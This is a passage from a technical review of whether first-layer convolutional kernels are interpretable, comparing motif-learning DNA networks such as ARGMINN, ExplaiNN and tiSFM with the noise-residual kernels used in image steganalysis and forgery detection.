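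On average, only 29 of the 320 first-layer kernels in a network matched a known motif in the databases, but 177 were "informative", which the researchers defined as having a score that varied between sequences. They concluded that the networks had found potentially new motifs.

Koo and Eddy's experiment suggests that many of the roughly 150 informative but unmatched kernels may be unmatched because they are fragments of known motifs. The definition of "informative" is also weak, since a varying score is not evidence that the network relies on the kernel.

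The matched kernels are more convincing because many of the same motifs appeared in many networks. The FOXA1 motif appeared in 838 of the 1,000 networks and the CTCF motif in 833. The training data included binding sites for six transcription factors, and the networks recovered the motifs of all six. They also recovered motifs for other proteins known to be important in the pancreas, such as RFX6, whose motif appeared in 556 networks. This repetition makes it unlikely that a kernel is an accident of one training run. The matches could still be wrong, because networks trained on the same data may learn the same fragments, which would then be matched to the same wrong motif.

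### ARGMINN's overlap penalty

Coarse pooling encourages kernels to learn whole motifs, but several kernels can still learn the same one. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both partial and duplicate motifs by adding a penalty to the training error of its network, ARGMINN, whenever two kernels respond to the same letters.

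At each position, ARGMINN identifies the kernel with the highest score. It then checks every other kernel that is active close enough to overlap with it. Each such pair adds

score of the other kernel × size of the top kernel's weights on the shared letters × size of the other kernel's weights on the shared letters

where "size" means the sum of the weights without their signs. Suppose the top kernel covers letters 100 to 109 and another kernel, with a score of 2, covers letters 106 to 115. They share four letters. If the top kernel's weights on those letters add up to 3 and the other's to 5, the penalty is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. It drops to zero if the second kernel stops responding there, or if either kernel gives up its weights on the shared letters. Two kernels can still split a long motif down the middle, because their weights then cover different letters.

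A second penalty, on the total size of the weights, removes weights that contribute little. Both penalties are off for the first quarter of training and then grow stronger, so the kernels have time to learn motifs before they compete for them. The layers above use attention, which assigns a weight to each position in the sequence. These layers take their input directly from the kernel scores, so a high attention weight can be traced to particular kernels at that position.

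Tseng and colleagues planted motifs in six artificial datasets and compared ARGMINN with a standard convolutional network. Each network had eight first-layer kernels:

| Planted motifs | Kernels matching nothing planted, standard | Kernels matching nothing planted, ARGMINN | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, ARGMINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 1 | 0 | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| TAL1, GATA1 | 5 | 0 | 83.8% | 88.4% |
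| E2F6, MAX | 3 | 0 | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| JUND (two forms), TEAD4 | 4 | 0 | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| REST (two halves) | 6 | 0 | 77.1% | 88.3% |
| SPI1, CTCF | 3 | 0 | 86.0% | 90.9% |

Tseng and colleagues list 11 planted motifs. ARGMINN learned each of these exactly once, while the standard network learned some of them up to four times. The list omits TEAD4, so readers cannot tell whether ARGMINN learned it. The results also come from the best of three training runs, so they do not show how often a run goes wrong.

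The standard network was a weak baseline because it has three convolutional layers before its first pooling step, and Koo and Eddy had already shown that such a design leaves fragments of motifs in the first layer. A network with coarse pooling straight after the first layer would have been a stronger baseline. But Tseng and colleagues also added their penalty to the standard network, and its kernels then showed clean motifs without duplicates, so the penalty works without the rest of ARGMINN.

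Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the standard network relied on the SPI1 motif. They built sequences that lacked the motif but contained short strings that strongly activated the network's kernels, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 55%. The network was evidently responding to something other than the whole motif. They write that ARGMINN resists this attack, but give no accuracy figure.

On real DNA, ARGMINN's advantage was smaller. Nine of its kernels matched no relevant motif, compared with 12 for the standard network. Its accuracy equaled the standard network's on one of five datasets and was 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points lower on the other four.

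ARGMINN's results on planted and real data differ most in how accurately it locates motifs. In the artificial sequences, at least 91% of the places it marked overlapped a planted motif. In four real datasets, only 19–33% overlapped a binding site found in separate laboratory work, and ARGMINN marked fewer than 4% of those sites. The laboratory data are incomplete, so some of the apparent errors may be real binding sites. But an ordinary motif-scanning program using ARGMINN's motifs was more precise on all four datasets. ARGMINN's kernels may therefore describe motifs well even where its attention weights are a poor guide to where proteins bind.

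### Planted tests in 2026

In *DeepGeSeq*, Li (2026) checked a software package for DNA networks by planting four motifs in random sequences and training a network with 20 kernels and pooling blocks of 30. The network reached an AUC of 0.993, and its kernels recovered all four motifs, as Koo and Eddy's results would predict for such coarse pooling. Two kernels learned the same motif, CEBPB. Li also estimated how much each kernel contributed to each answer, and the kernels that held a motif contributed most to the answer for that motif. These estimates rely on gradients, with the weaknesses already seen in the sleep network, but here they agreed with the known correct answer.

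Li's results on real mouse DNA show how much a match depends on the motif database. In one network, 320 of the 600 kernels matched a motif in the JASPAR database, while all 600 matched one in CIS-BP. In a second network, with shorter kernels, 137 of 320 matched JASPAR but only 97 matched CIS-BP. Each network's kernels were the same in both comparisons, so a match rate means little unless the database and threshold are reported with it.

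Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, planted pairs of motifs to test whether attention can reveal which transcription factors work together. Their positive sequences contain three pairs, with the partners 8 to 15 letters apart. The negative sequences contain one to three single motifs, at least 40 letters apart. Because the positive sequences contain six motifs and the negative ones at most three, a network could tell the classes apart by counting motifs, without learning anything about pairs. A researcher who plants motifs knows what the sequences contain, but a network has to learn a planted feature only if it can't predict the labels without it.

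Their networks also show a conflict between making interactions readable and making individual kernels readable. The attention layer needs accurate positions to measure the distance between motifs, so Jabeen and Ben-Hur use blocks of four or fewer. In Koo and Eddy's networks, first-layer kernels learned mostly fragments of motifs when blocks were that small. Jabeen and Ben-Hur nevertheless name each kernel after its closest match in a database. If a name is wrong, a correctly detected interaction would be attributed to the wrong proteins.

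Planted motifs can also test a trained network. *inMOTIFin*, a program that JASPAR now includes, inserts motifs into background sequences so researchers can measure how the network's output changes. In one demonstration, it inserted the GATA and TAL motifs into sequences given to a network trained to detect them. This tests whether the network relies on the motif itself, wherever in the network its parts are stored.

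Many genomics researchers no longer expect to read motifs from the first layer. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, that unconstrained first-layer kernels do not reliably learn motifs, and that learning stable motifs requires strong constraints such as coarse pooling. In *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics*, Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues (2025) prefer to train an unconstrained network and then analyse it as a whole. They argue that built-in biological knowledge makes it harder to learn complex or unknown rules.

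The usual method is to estimate how much each DNA letter contributed to the output, then group the important stretches into motifs with the program TF-MoDISco. Ovek Baydar and colleagues did this with 1,259 networks to create a new JASPAR collection covering 240 transcription factors. But when Tseng and colleagues applied the method to their standard networks across the six artificial datasets, it produced 43 patterns that matched no planted motif. The curators of the new JASPAR collection therefore also checked its motifs against separate laboratory measurements of what each protein binds.

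## DNA networks whose first layer is a database of known motifs

A free kernel may hold only a fragment of a motif, and a database search may give it the wrong name. Researchers can try to avoid both problems by copying known motifs into the kernels before training, so that every kernel has a name from the start. Two systems published in June 2023, ExplaiNN and tiSFM, used this method on the same measurements of mouse immune cells.

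The results for ExplaiNN and tiSFM seem to conflict. With fixed motif kernels, ExplaiNN did much worse than with free ones, while tiSFM beat the reference network. When training could change the kernels, more than a third of ExplaiNN's stopped matching the motifs they started from, while most of tiSFM's stayed close. The main reason for the difference is probably that, when combining motif scores, tiSFM lets one motif change the effect of another and ExplaiNN does not.

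Most DNA in a cell is tightly packed, and transcription factors bind mainly where it is open. The measurements cover about 512,600 stretches of mouse DNA and record how open, or accessible, each is in 81 types of immune cell. The reference network, AI-TAC, has free kernels, three convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Its designers had to switch off kernels one at a time after training to find out which motifs it used.

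### ExplaiNN: one unit per kernel

In most networks the later layers mix the kernels' scores. Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, keep them apart. Their network consists of independent units, each with a single kernel 19 letters wide. The unit passes the kernel's scores through an exponential function, which exaggerates strong matches, and keeps the highest value in each block of seven positions. A small network with 100 nodes turns these values into one number, u. The prediction for cell type c is a weighted sum:

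prediction(c) = w(c,1)·u₁ + w(c,2)·u₂ + … + w(c,N)·u_N + constant

Suppose a unit outputs 2 for some sequence, and its weight is 0.5 for B cells and −0.1 for T cells. It then adds 1 to the B-cell prediction and subtracts 0.2 from the T-cell prediction. Novakovsky and colleagues call this product of output and weight the unit's importance score. The score is exact because the network adds these products to make its predictions, whereas the impact score for the sleep network's kernels was estimated from gradients.

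A unit's weight can be misleading without its importance score. Novakovsky and colleagues also trained ExplaiNN to predict where 50 transcription factors bind. Several units with the CTCF motif had negative weights for CTCF, as if the protein's own motif counted against its binding. But these units had negligible importance scores, so they had almost no effect on that prediction.

With free kernels, adding up separate units reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. In the binding test, ExplaiNN beat three convolutional networks and nearly matched DanQ, a more complex network. On the immune-cell data, its average correlation with the measurements was within 1–2% of AI-TAC's, although AI-TAC predicted more individual sequences well.

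### Freezing and releasing the JASPAR motifs

Novakovsky and colleagues then filled the kernels with motifs from JASPAR, the database from the planted-motif tests, and froze them. Training could still adjust the layers above. They used all 746 vertebrate motifs, each in both reading directions, which made 1,492 units. They also built networks of 300 to 1,000 units from less repetitive selections.

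All these networks did much worse than both AI-TAC and the version of ExplaiNN with 300 free kernels. Some units were still informative. For example, the unit with the motif of Lef1, a protein that helps establish T cells, was important for predicting accessibility in T cells. Novakovsky and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the many JASPAR motifs of proteins irrelevant to immune cells. But training can give an irrelevant unit a weight near zero, and the largest network also contained the relevant motifs.

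The way they copied the motifs may have contributed. Instead of taking logarithms, as a weight matrix does, Novakovsky and colleagues simply subtracted 0.25 from each letter's frequency. For one position of a motif, this gives:

| Letter | Frequency | Weight matrix | ExplaiNN kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.80 | 1.68 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.10 | −1.32 | −0.15 |
| C or T | 0.05 | −2.32 | −0.20 |

In the weight matrix, a C at this position lowers the score by more than a G raises it. In the kernel, a C lowers the score by only about a third as much as a G raises it. The kernel therefore gives high scores to some sequences with wrong letters that would score low under the original matrix, and training cannot correct this while the kernel is frozen.

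When Novakovsky and colleagues let training change the kernels, accuracy approached AI-TAC's, but more than 35% of the kernels no longer had a significant match to their starting motif in Tomtom, the program for comparing motifs. One of these kernels began as the motif of TFAP2C. While it was frozen, its unit contributed nothing in any type of immune cell. Once training could change it, the kernel came to resemble the motif of EBF1, a protein that B cells need to maintain their identity, and its unit became important for predicting accessibility in B cells. Both motifs have a run of Cs followed closely by a run of Gs, and this partial similarity may have made the change easy.

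This kernel is better evidence of learning than the audio kernels that stayed near the mel scale, because it moved away from its starting values to a motif that biologists would expect. But the move made its original label wrong, and a biologist who trusted that label would conclude that TFAP2C controls accessibility in B cells. Getting the right name requires searching the database again after training, which copying the motifs was supposed to make unnecessary.

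Plant DNA gave a similar result. *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe* describes networks that predict the activity of plant promoters, with a first layer that starts as 78 known motifs. In the network trained on the combined data, only ten kernels significantly matched any of the 78 after training. That network was also less accurate than the others, so some of its kernels may have lost their motifs without learning anything useful instead.

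### tiSFM step by step

Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues (2023), in *An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning*, fill the first layer of tiSFM with 862 weight matrices for mouse transcription factors from the cisBP database. Each later step keeps one number per motif, so the numbers keep their names all the way to the output. Leaving aside an optional attention step at the start, the network works like this:

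1. Motif i slides along the DNA and gives a raw score mᵢ(t) at each position t. The network converts it into a value between 0 and 1, sᵢ(t) = σ(aᵢ·mᵢ(t) + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training sets the scale aᵢ and the offset bᵢ, which determine how good a match must be before it counts.
2. A weighted average over all positions gives one value per motif, xᵢ = Σ wᵢ(t)·sᵢ(t). The weight wᵢ(t) is e^(αᵢ·sᵢ(t)), divided by the sum of these terms over all positions. Training sets αᵢ.
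3. Other motifs strengthen or weaken this value: zᵢ = xᵢ · σ(Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₘxₘ). Training sets the table A.
4. The prediction for cell type c is a weighted sum, B(c,1)·z₁ + … + B(c,m)·zₘ, plus a constant.

The parameter α determines whether the network counts matches or looks only for the best one. Here are two invented sequences with four positions each:

| Values of s | Result with α = 0 | Result with α = 10 |
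|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A second match raises the result when α is 0 but makes no difference when α is 10. Balcı and colleagues expected proteins with less specific motifs to depend more on having several binding sites, which would mean a low α. The trained values fit this expectation, as α was strongly correlated with motif specificity and was highest for CTCF.

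For the third step, suppose one motif has a value of 0.8 and a second motif affects it with a weight of 3. If the second motif is absent, the first motif's value becomes 0.8 × σ(0) = 0.40. If the second motif has a value of 0.5, the first motif's value becomes 0.8 × σ(1.5) = 0.65. The effect of the first motif therefore depends on the second, which is impossible in ExplaiNN.

The final weights agree with what immunologists know. Pax5 and Ebf1 had large weights for B cells, Cebpb and Sfpi1 for myeloid cells, and Rorc for innate lymphoid cells. Balcı and colleagues trained the network ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data. These regulators were among the ten strongest motifs every time. The motifs for T cells were less consistent.

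In a second experiment, they trained tiSFM to predict how accessibility changes as one cell type develops into another. At the point where T cells split into the CD4 and CD8 types, the network gave a negative weight to the motif of Zbtb7b, a known repressor that CD4 cells need. This motif had not stood out when the network predicted accessibility for T cells as a single group.

But the final weights don't give a motif's whole effect. CTCF had the largest total influence on other motifs in the third step, yet its final weights did not place it among the strongest motifs for any cell type. The table A has 862 × 862 (about 743,000) weights, most of the network's roughly one million. Balcı and colleagues summarise it by adding up the sizes of each motif's weights, but this total doesn't show which other motifs a motif affects or whether it strengthens or weakens them.

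The network also leaves most of the variation unexplained. For all the neural networks in the comparison, R² (the share of variation explained) averaged about 0.2 on the main task and was about 0.05 for changes during development. A motif with a small weight may therefore matter for accessibility in ways that none of these networks captured.

### tiSFM's accuracy and how far its kernels moved

The full version of tiSFM beat AI-TAC for every group of cells, whether its kernels were fixed or released. It has about a third as many weights as AI-TAC. When Balcı and colleagues left out individual steps, they found that the interactions between motifs contributed most to the gain.

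Balcı and colleagues first trained the rest of the network with the kernels fixed, then let the kernels change for only about ten more passes through the data. Afterwards, 92% of the kernels were still closer to their original motif than to any other in the collection. They conclude that letting the kernels change improves accuracy without making the network harder to interpret.

The 92% is not directly comparable with ExplaiNN's 35%. Novakovsky and colleagues tested whether a released kernel still resembled its original more than chance would explain, whereas Balcı and colleagues tested whether it had become more similar to some other motif than to its original. A kernel could lose most of its shape and still pass the second test, as long as it did not come to resemble another motif more closely. A kernel can also fail that test after changing only slightly, because cisBP contains many near-copies.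 For example, the Dlx1 kernel ended up closest to the motif of Dlx3, a protein from the same family.

### What the attention step does to the reading

Before the kernels see the DNA, an optional attention step can change it. The step calculates four values for each position from the whole 300-letter sequence and adds them to the four that stand for the letter:

input to the kernels = DNA + attention(DNA + p)

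Here p is a learned number for each position, which allows the network to treat the centre of the sequence differently from the ends.

If a position holds an A, and the attention step adds −0.6 to the value for A and 0.8 to the value for G, the kernel receives 0.4 for A and 0.8 for G. With the weight matrix in the table above, an ordinary A scores −1.32, but the altered position scores 0.4 × (−1.32) + 0.8 × 1.68 = 0.82, as if the letter were mostly a G.

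Anyone who inspects the kernels will still find exact copies of the database motifs, but a high score for Pax5 no longer means that the DNA contains the Pax5 motif. The attention step may have created the match using letters far from the matched position. An inspector could check how often this happens by scanning the original DNA with the same matrices and comparing the scores.

Balcı and colleagues claim that fixed kernels can beat AI-TAC, but they make this claim for the full network, which includes attention. They found that attention improved accuracy when the kernels were fixed and the interactions were present, but slightly reduced it when the kernels could be adjusted. They suggest that attention may do the same job as adjusting the kernels, and they prefer adjustment. An adjusted kernel is also easier to inspect than attention, because it stays the same for every sequence.

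### Why fixed kernels failed in one network and worked in the other

The two experiments differ in more than the design of the network:

| | ExplaiNN | tiSFM |
|---|---|---|
| Motifs | 746 from JASPAR, for vertebrates | 862 from cisBP, for mice |
| Main prediction | 81 cell types | 8 groups of cell types |
| Trainable above fixed kernels | A small network per motif, and the final weights | Scale, offset and pooling per motif, interactions, attention, and the final weights |
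| Interactions between different motifs | None | Yes |
| Release of the kernels | During the main training | After training with fixed kernels |

The interactions most likely explain the difference in accuracy. Balcı and colleagues also tested a basic version of tiSFM without interactions or attention. They report that it could beat AI-TAC once they allowed training to change its kernels, which suggests that it did not when the kernels were fixed. If so, the two studies agree that a purely additive network with fixed motifs is less accurate than AI-TAC, and that training the kernels closes most or all of the gap.

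The frozen ExplaiNN may have overfitted, and its problem is unlikely to be a lack of flexibility within each unit. Judging by its layer sizes, each of its 1,492 units has more than 3,000 weights above its kernel, which gives the network about five million weights. By comparison, tiSFM has three trainable numbers per motif before the interactions.

tiSFM also had an easier task. Balcı and colleagues predicted each group's accessibility relative to the other groups, and differences within a group are harder to predict than differences between groups. They retrained AI-TAC for this task, but its original designers had tuned it for the 81 separate cell types, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The choice of database probably matters less, because related proteins in different vertebrates tend to bind very similar motifs.

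The order of training probably explains much of the difference in drift. By the time Balcı and colleagues released their kernels, the rest of the network had adapted to them, so a large change to a kernel would have disrupted layers that worked well. In ExplaiNN, the kernels could change while the layers above them were still untrained. The EBF1 case shows how a unit without a useful motif can then acquire one. An experimenter could test this explanation by releasing ExplaiNN's kernels only after training the other layers.

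### What additivity costs

In an additive network, adding a second motif has the same effect whether or not the first is present. Suppose the true activity of a stretch of DNA is 1 with neither of two motifs, 2 with either one and 8 with both. The closest an additive network can come, if all four cases are equally common, is:

| Motifs present | True activity | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
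| Neither | 1 | −0.25 |
| First only | 2 | 3.25 |
| Second only | 2 | 3.25 |
| Both | 8 | 6.75 |

The network underestimates the pair and overestimates each motif alone. A reader who trusted the weights would conclude that each motif raises activity by 3.5, although each alone raises it by only 1.

Novakovsky and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on fruit fly enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. They compared ExplaiNN with DeepSTARR, a network with four convolutional layers. For developmental enhancers, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.61 with ExplaiNN and 0.68 with DeepSTARR. For housekeeping enhancers, which are active in most cells, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.74. Novakovsky and colleagues attribute the gap to cooperation between motifs, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

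Novakovsky and colleagues tested for cooperation directly by placing one motif in the centre of random sequences and moving a second one closer to it. When certain motifs were near each other, DeepSTARR's predictions rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. ExplaiNN's predictions changed no more than they did for GGGCT, a string with no known role. ExplaiNN could detect cooperation between two copies of the same motif, because the small network in each unit receives the values of that unit's kernel from every part of the sequence. It lost this ability when they replaced the small network with a single highest value.

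A free kernel can partly overcome the limit. If two short motifs always occur a fixed distance apart, one 19-letter kernel can learn both as a single pattern. ExplaiNN did this for nuclear receptors, proteins that often bind to two similar half-motifs. A fixed kernel can match the combined pattern only if the database already lists it, which may be another reason the frozen networks did badly.

tiSFM's interactions are also limited. They take place after pooling, when the network has discarded the positions, so it cannot tell whether two motifs are 10 or 200 letters apart. They are also the same in every cell type, although two proteins can cooperate only in cells that make both. Balcı and colleagues tried applying attention to the motif scores before pooling, which would have kept the distances. But the final weights then picked out fewer of the known regulators and varied more between training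 runs.

How much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions depends on the task. Novakovsky and colleagues suggest that complex interactions may be rare in most genomic data, or too specific to single enhancers for a network to learn. However, *Quantifying the impact of genetic mutations on enhancer dynamics* (2025) reports that a deep network consistently beat linear ones at predicting enhancer activity, and attributes the advantage to the arrangement of the motifs.

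### Near-identical motifs sharing credit

Proteins from the same family often bind almost the same DNA. If two motifs always have the same value x, a network's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights:

| Weight of first motif | Weight of second motif | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2x |
| 1 | 1 | 2x |
| 5 | −3 | 2x |

These solutions fit the data equally well, but a biologist would interpret them very differently. In the last row, the second protein even appears to reduce accessibility.

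Balcı and colleagues reduce the problem with a penalty that sets small weights to zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. As they increased its strength, the remaining motifs became less similar to each other, and accuracy did not fall. But the penalty keeps the motif that fits slightly better, which need not belong to the right protein. For blood stem cells, tiSFM consistently selected Hoxc9, which has no established role there. Its motif contains that of Hoxa9, which is known to be essential for these cells. The ten training runs used the same fixed motifs, so the same error could occur in all of them.

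Data on gene activity can help distinguish transcription factors from the same family. *EpiGePT* describes a network that scans DNA for the motifs of 711 human transcription factors and multiplies each motif's score by how active the factor's gene is in the cell type. If Hoxa9 and Hoxc9 both score 8, but only the Hoxa9 gene is active, with a level of 2, the network receives 16 for Hoxa9 and 0 for Hoxc9. This method works only when the cells make one family member and not the other. The network also has a second branch that processes the DNA without named motifs, so the named scores may account for only part of the prediction.

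Novakovsky and colleagues instead replaced ExplaiNN's units with 350 complete networks, each trained in advance to predict where one mouse protein binds. The combined system nearly matched AI-TAC, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.36. It gave high importance to Pax5 in B cells and almost none to Pax3 and Pax7, which control muscle development.

This agrees with biology, but it may be partly circular. Researchers usually measure a protein's binding sites in cells that make the protein, so the sites for Pax5 would come mostly from B cells. The comparison sequences came from DNA accessible in many kinds of mouse cells. A network could therefore learn to recognise B-cell DNA in general, including the EBF1 motif, and still carry the label "Pax5". Each unit is also a whole network instead of one kernel, so a reader can no longer check its label by looking at a motif.

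### Fixed motifs and large genomic models since 2025

Models that use fixed motifs can be very accurate when the task suits them. *Motif-based models accurately predict cell type-specific distal regulatory elements* (Cornejo-Páramo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Bag-of-Motifs, which uses boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. It counts how often each known motif occurs in a 500-letter stretch of DNA, ignoring order and spacing. The trees then use these counts to predict the cell type in which the stretch is accessible. Unlike a weighted sum, the trees can represent combinations of motifs.

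Researchers compared Bag-of-Motifs with Enformer and DNABERT, two large neural networks that they had adapted to the task, on 17 cell types from mouse embryos. Bag-of-Motifs had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.93, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. Its reported percentage leads imply scores of about 0.70 for Enformer and 0.30 for DNABERT.

However, Cornejo-Páramo and colleagues used only DNA that is accessible in a single cell type, where distinctive motifs are most useful. When they added DNA that is accessible in several cell types, the coefficient fell to 0.32. For fruit-fly housekeeping enhancers, their model's correlation was 0.78, slightly above DeepSTARR's 0.74, but for developmental enhancers it was only 0.42, far below DeepSTARR's 0.68. They trained their model on less than a sixth as much data as DeepSTARR, which may account for part of the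 gap.

The counts are also harder to interpret than they seem, because the system was most accurate with a very lenient threshold, at which up to half of the matches could be due to chance and motifs covered about 83% of the DNA. A count of three for a motif does not mean that the protein has three binding sites. Cornejo-Páramo and colleagues tested the most important motifs in living cells by inserting them into an artificial enhancer. Motifs chosen for liver cells produced more activity in liver cells than in blood cells, and the reverse was true for motifs chosen for blood cells. But enhancers with the same motifs in different arrangements varied in activity by a factor of 3 to 83, and a system that ignores arrangement cannot predict this variation.

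Jabeen and Ben-Hur compared fixed and trainable kernels in their networks for detecting pairs of motifs. The fixed kernels, filled with JASPAR motifs, identified the interacting proteins more accurately but classified the sequences less accurately. The sequences were artificial and contained planted motifs, so undiscovered motifs are unlikely to explain the lower classification accuracy. Jabeen and Ben-Hur had merged similar motifs into clusters, and a merged motif may fit each of its members less well than a trained kernel would.

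Some researchers also give the later layers a biological meaning. *Characterizing the regulatory logic of transcriptional control at the DNA sequence level* (2025) describes a model of a fruit-fly gene whose first layer holds weight matrices for known proteins. The later layers calculate how often each protein occupies its site, how the proteins help each other and how enhancers compete. A reader can follow the calculation from start to finish, but the model's designers must know the relevant proteins and rules in advance.

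Most large models do not start from a database of known motifs. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* presents a Google DeepMind network, AlphaGenome, that predicts how genetic variants affect DNA accessibility and protein binding better than two earlier networks, Borzoi and ChromBPNet. According to *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* (2026), AlphaGenome processes a million DNA letters at once and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement in human cells. Neither ExplaiNN nor tiSFM was built for this scale. Bag-of-Motifs could detect a variant only if the variant changed the number of matches to some motif.

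Bag-of-Motifs' lead over Enformer and DNABERT is also weak evidence about large models in general, because large models vary so much in performance. *GENEB* (2026) compares many of them, and on its one accessibility test, two models with three billion weights each had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.73 and 0.54.

Researchers still usually get a list of motifs by training a network with free kernels and then extracting the motifs from it. For *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026), researchers trained ChromBPNet separately for 203 human cell types, kept the models for 189 of them and extracted motifs from those models. Models that divide DNA into chunks of several letters are harder to analyse this way. For these models, *TPCAV* (2026) proposes instead giving the trained network examples of a known concept, such as a motif, and testing how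 strongly its predictions depend on that concept.

*Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (2025) uses ExplaiNN without fixed kernels to discover the motifs of poorly studied human transcription factors. A fixed layer would be little help with a protein whose motif is not yet in any database.

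## Noise-residual kernels in image forensics

The motif kernels of ExplaiNN and tiSFM are named after proteins, and a biologist can use those names in an explanation. Researchers who look for hidden messages and edits in photographs also put hand-designed kernels in the first layers of their networks, but mainly to reduce errors. These kernels remove most of the picture and keep the faint noise in which messages and edits leave traces.

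Networks usually did better with noise-residual kernels, especially when training data were scarce. In 2018 a network called SRNet learned to do the same job without them, but it needed more data. The kernels have done little to explain the networks' decisions, because an examiner would not cite any kernel's pattern as a reason for calling an image fake.

### Removing the picture

Steganography hides a message in an image by changing many pixels very slightly, and steganalysis detects such messages. Researchers often test detectors on the hiding algorithms WOW, S-UNIWARD and HILL, which make most of their changes in textured areas. Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021) illustrate this in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*. Edits also leave faint traces. *A Noise and Edge extraction-based dual-branch method for Shallowfake and Deepfake Localization* (2024) explains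 that blurring or resizing changes how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and that an object pasted from another photograph usually has different noise from the rest of the image.

Image content interferes with both tasks. Bayar and Stamm (2018) note in *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* that ordinary convolutional networks tend to learn what an image shows instead of how someone has processed it.

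A high-pass kernel suppresses gradual changes in brightness and keeps abrupt ones. One example is (1, −3, 3, −1), which Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2017), in *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks*, use to detect edits. Suppose a row of pixels brightens steadily from 100 to 112, and a hidden message changes the fourth pixel from 106 to 107:

| Original stretch | Score | Altered stretch | Score |
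|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 104, 106 | 0 | 100, 102, 104, 107 | −1 |
| 102, 104, 106, 108 | 0 | 102, 104, 107, 108 | 3 |
| 104, 106, 108, 110 | 0 | 104, 107, 108, 110 | −3 |
| 106, 108, 110, 112 | 0 | 107, 108, 110, 112 | 1 |

The gradient disappears and the change of one brightness level remains. Forensic researchers call such scores the noise residual. Sharp outlines also remain. For example, the stretch 100, 100, 200, 200 scores 200, far more than the message. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore sort the residuals into three levels, so that a score of 200 counts no more than a score of 10.

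### Kernels from the rich models

The spatial rich model (SRM), which Jessica Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published in 2012, was the standard tool for detecting hidden messages in images before neural networks replaced it. It calculates residuals with many high-pass kernels, rounds them, and counts how often each combination of neighbouring values occurs. If the residuals are rounded to three levels, four neighbouring pixels have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. Rich models produce tens of thousands of these counts, and a separate classifier uses them to decide whether the image contains a message.

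Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, prints one of the SRM kernels, a symmetrical pattern of five by five weights. These are the weights before division by 12:

| Position in the kernel | Number of weights | Value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1 | −12 |
| Directly beside, above or below the centre | 4 | 8 |
| Diagonally next to the centre | 4 | −6 |
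| Middle of each outer side | 4 | −2 |
| Corners | 4 | −1 |
| Rest of the outer edge | 8 | 2 |

The 25 weights add up to zero, so the kernel ignores any area of uniform brightness.

Early steganalysis networks used these kernels too. Xu-Net (2016) has a single fixed high-pass kernel. Ye-Net (2017), presented in *Deep Learning Hierarchical Representations for Image Steganalysis*, starts with 30 SRM kernels, which training then adjusts. Yedroudj-Net (2018) keeps its 30 kernels fixed. Chaumont writes that the kernels speed up training and are probably necessary when only about 4,000 pairs of images, with and without a message, are available. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* (2016) cites some researchers' stronger view that high-pass filtering is mandatory for such networks.

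The designers of Yedroudj-Net compared these systems in *Yedrouj-Net*. The table gives error rates, for which 50% is no better than guessing. The length of the message is in bits per pixel:

| Hiding algorithm and message length | SRM with a separate classifier | Xu-Net | Ye-Net | Yedroudj-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW, 0.2 | 36.5% | 32.4% | 33.1% | 27.8% |
| WOW, 0.4 | 25.5% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 14.1% |
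| S-UNIWARD, 0.2 | 36.6% | 39.1% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| S-UNIWARD, 0.4 | 24.7% | 27.2% | 31.2% | 22.8% |

Ye-Net and Yedroudj-Net start with similar sets of kernels, but their error rates differ by 3 to 9 points. Error rates therefore depend heavily on the rest of the network and on whether training is allowed to change the kernels. On S-UNIWARD, the hand-designed system still beat two of the three networks.

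### Bayar and Stamm's constrained layer

Belhassen Bayar and Matthew Stamm wanted a network to learn its own kernels for detecting edits without learning the picture's content. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection*, they introduced a layer whose kernels must have a centre weight of −1 and other weights that sum to 1. Such a kernel predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the pixel's actual value, so its output is the prediction error.

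Training alone would break the rule, so the network restores it after each step by dividing the outer weights by their sum and setting the centre weight to −1. For example, if a training step produces (0.3, −0.9, 0.5), the outer weights sum to 0.8 and the corrected kernel is (0.375, −1, 0.625).

This constraint is much looser than a formula such as the sinc function. A 5×5 kernel has 25 weights, and the constraint leaves 23 of them free. Chaumont's example satisfies it, because after division by 12 its centre is −1 and its other weights sum to 1. But so does (0, −1, 1), which gives a score of 2 along the brightening row in the earlier example. The constraint guarantees only that the kernel outputs zero where brightness is uniform. *Constrained R-CNN* (2019) reports that objects are still clearly recognisable in the output of a trained constrained layer.

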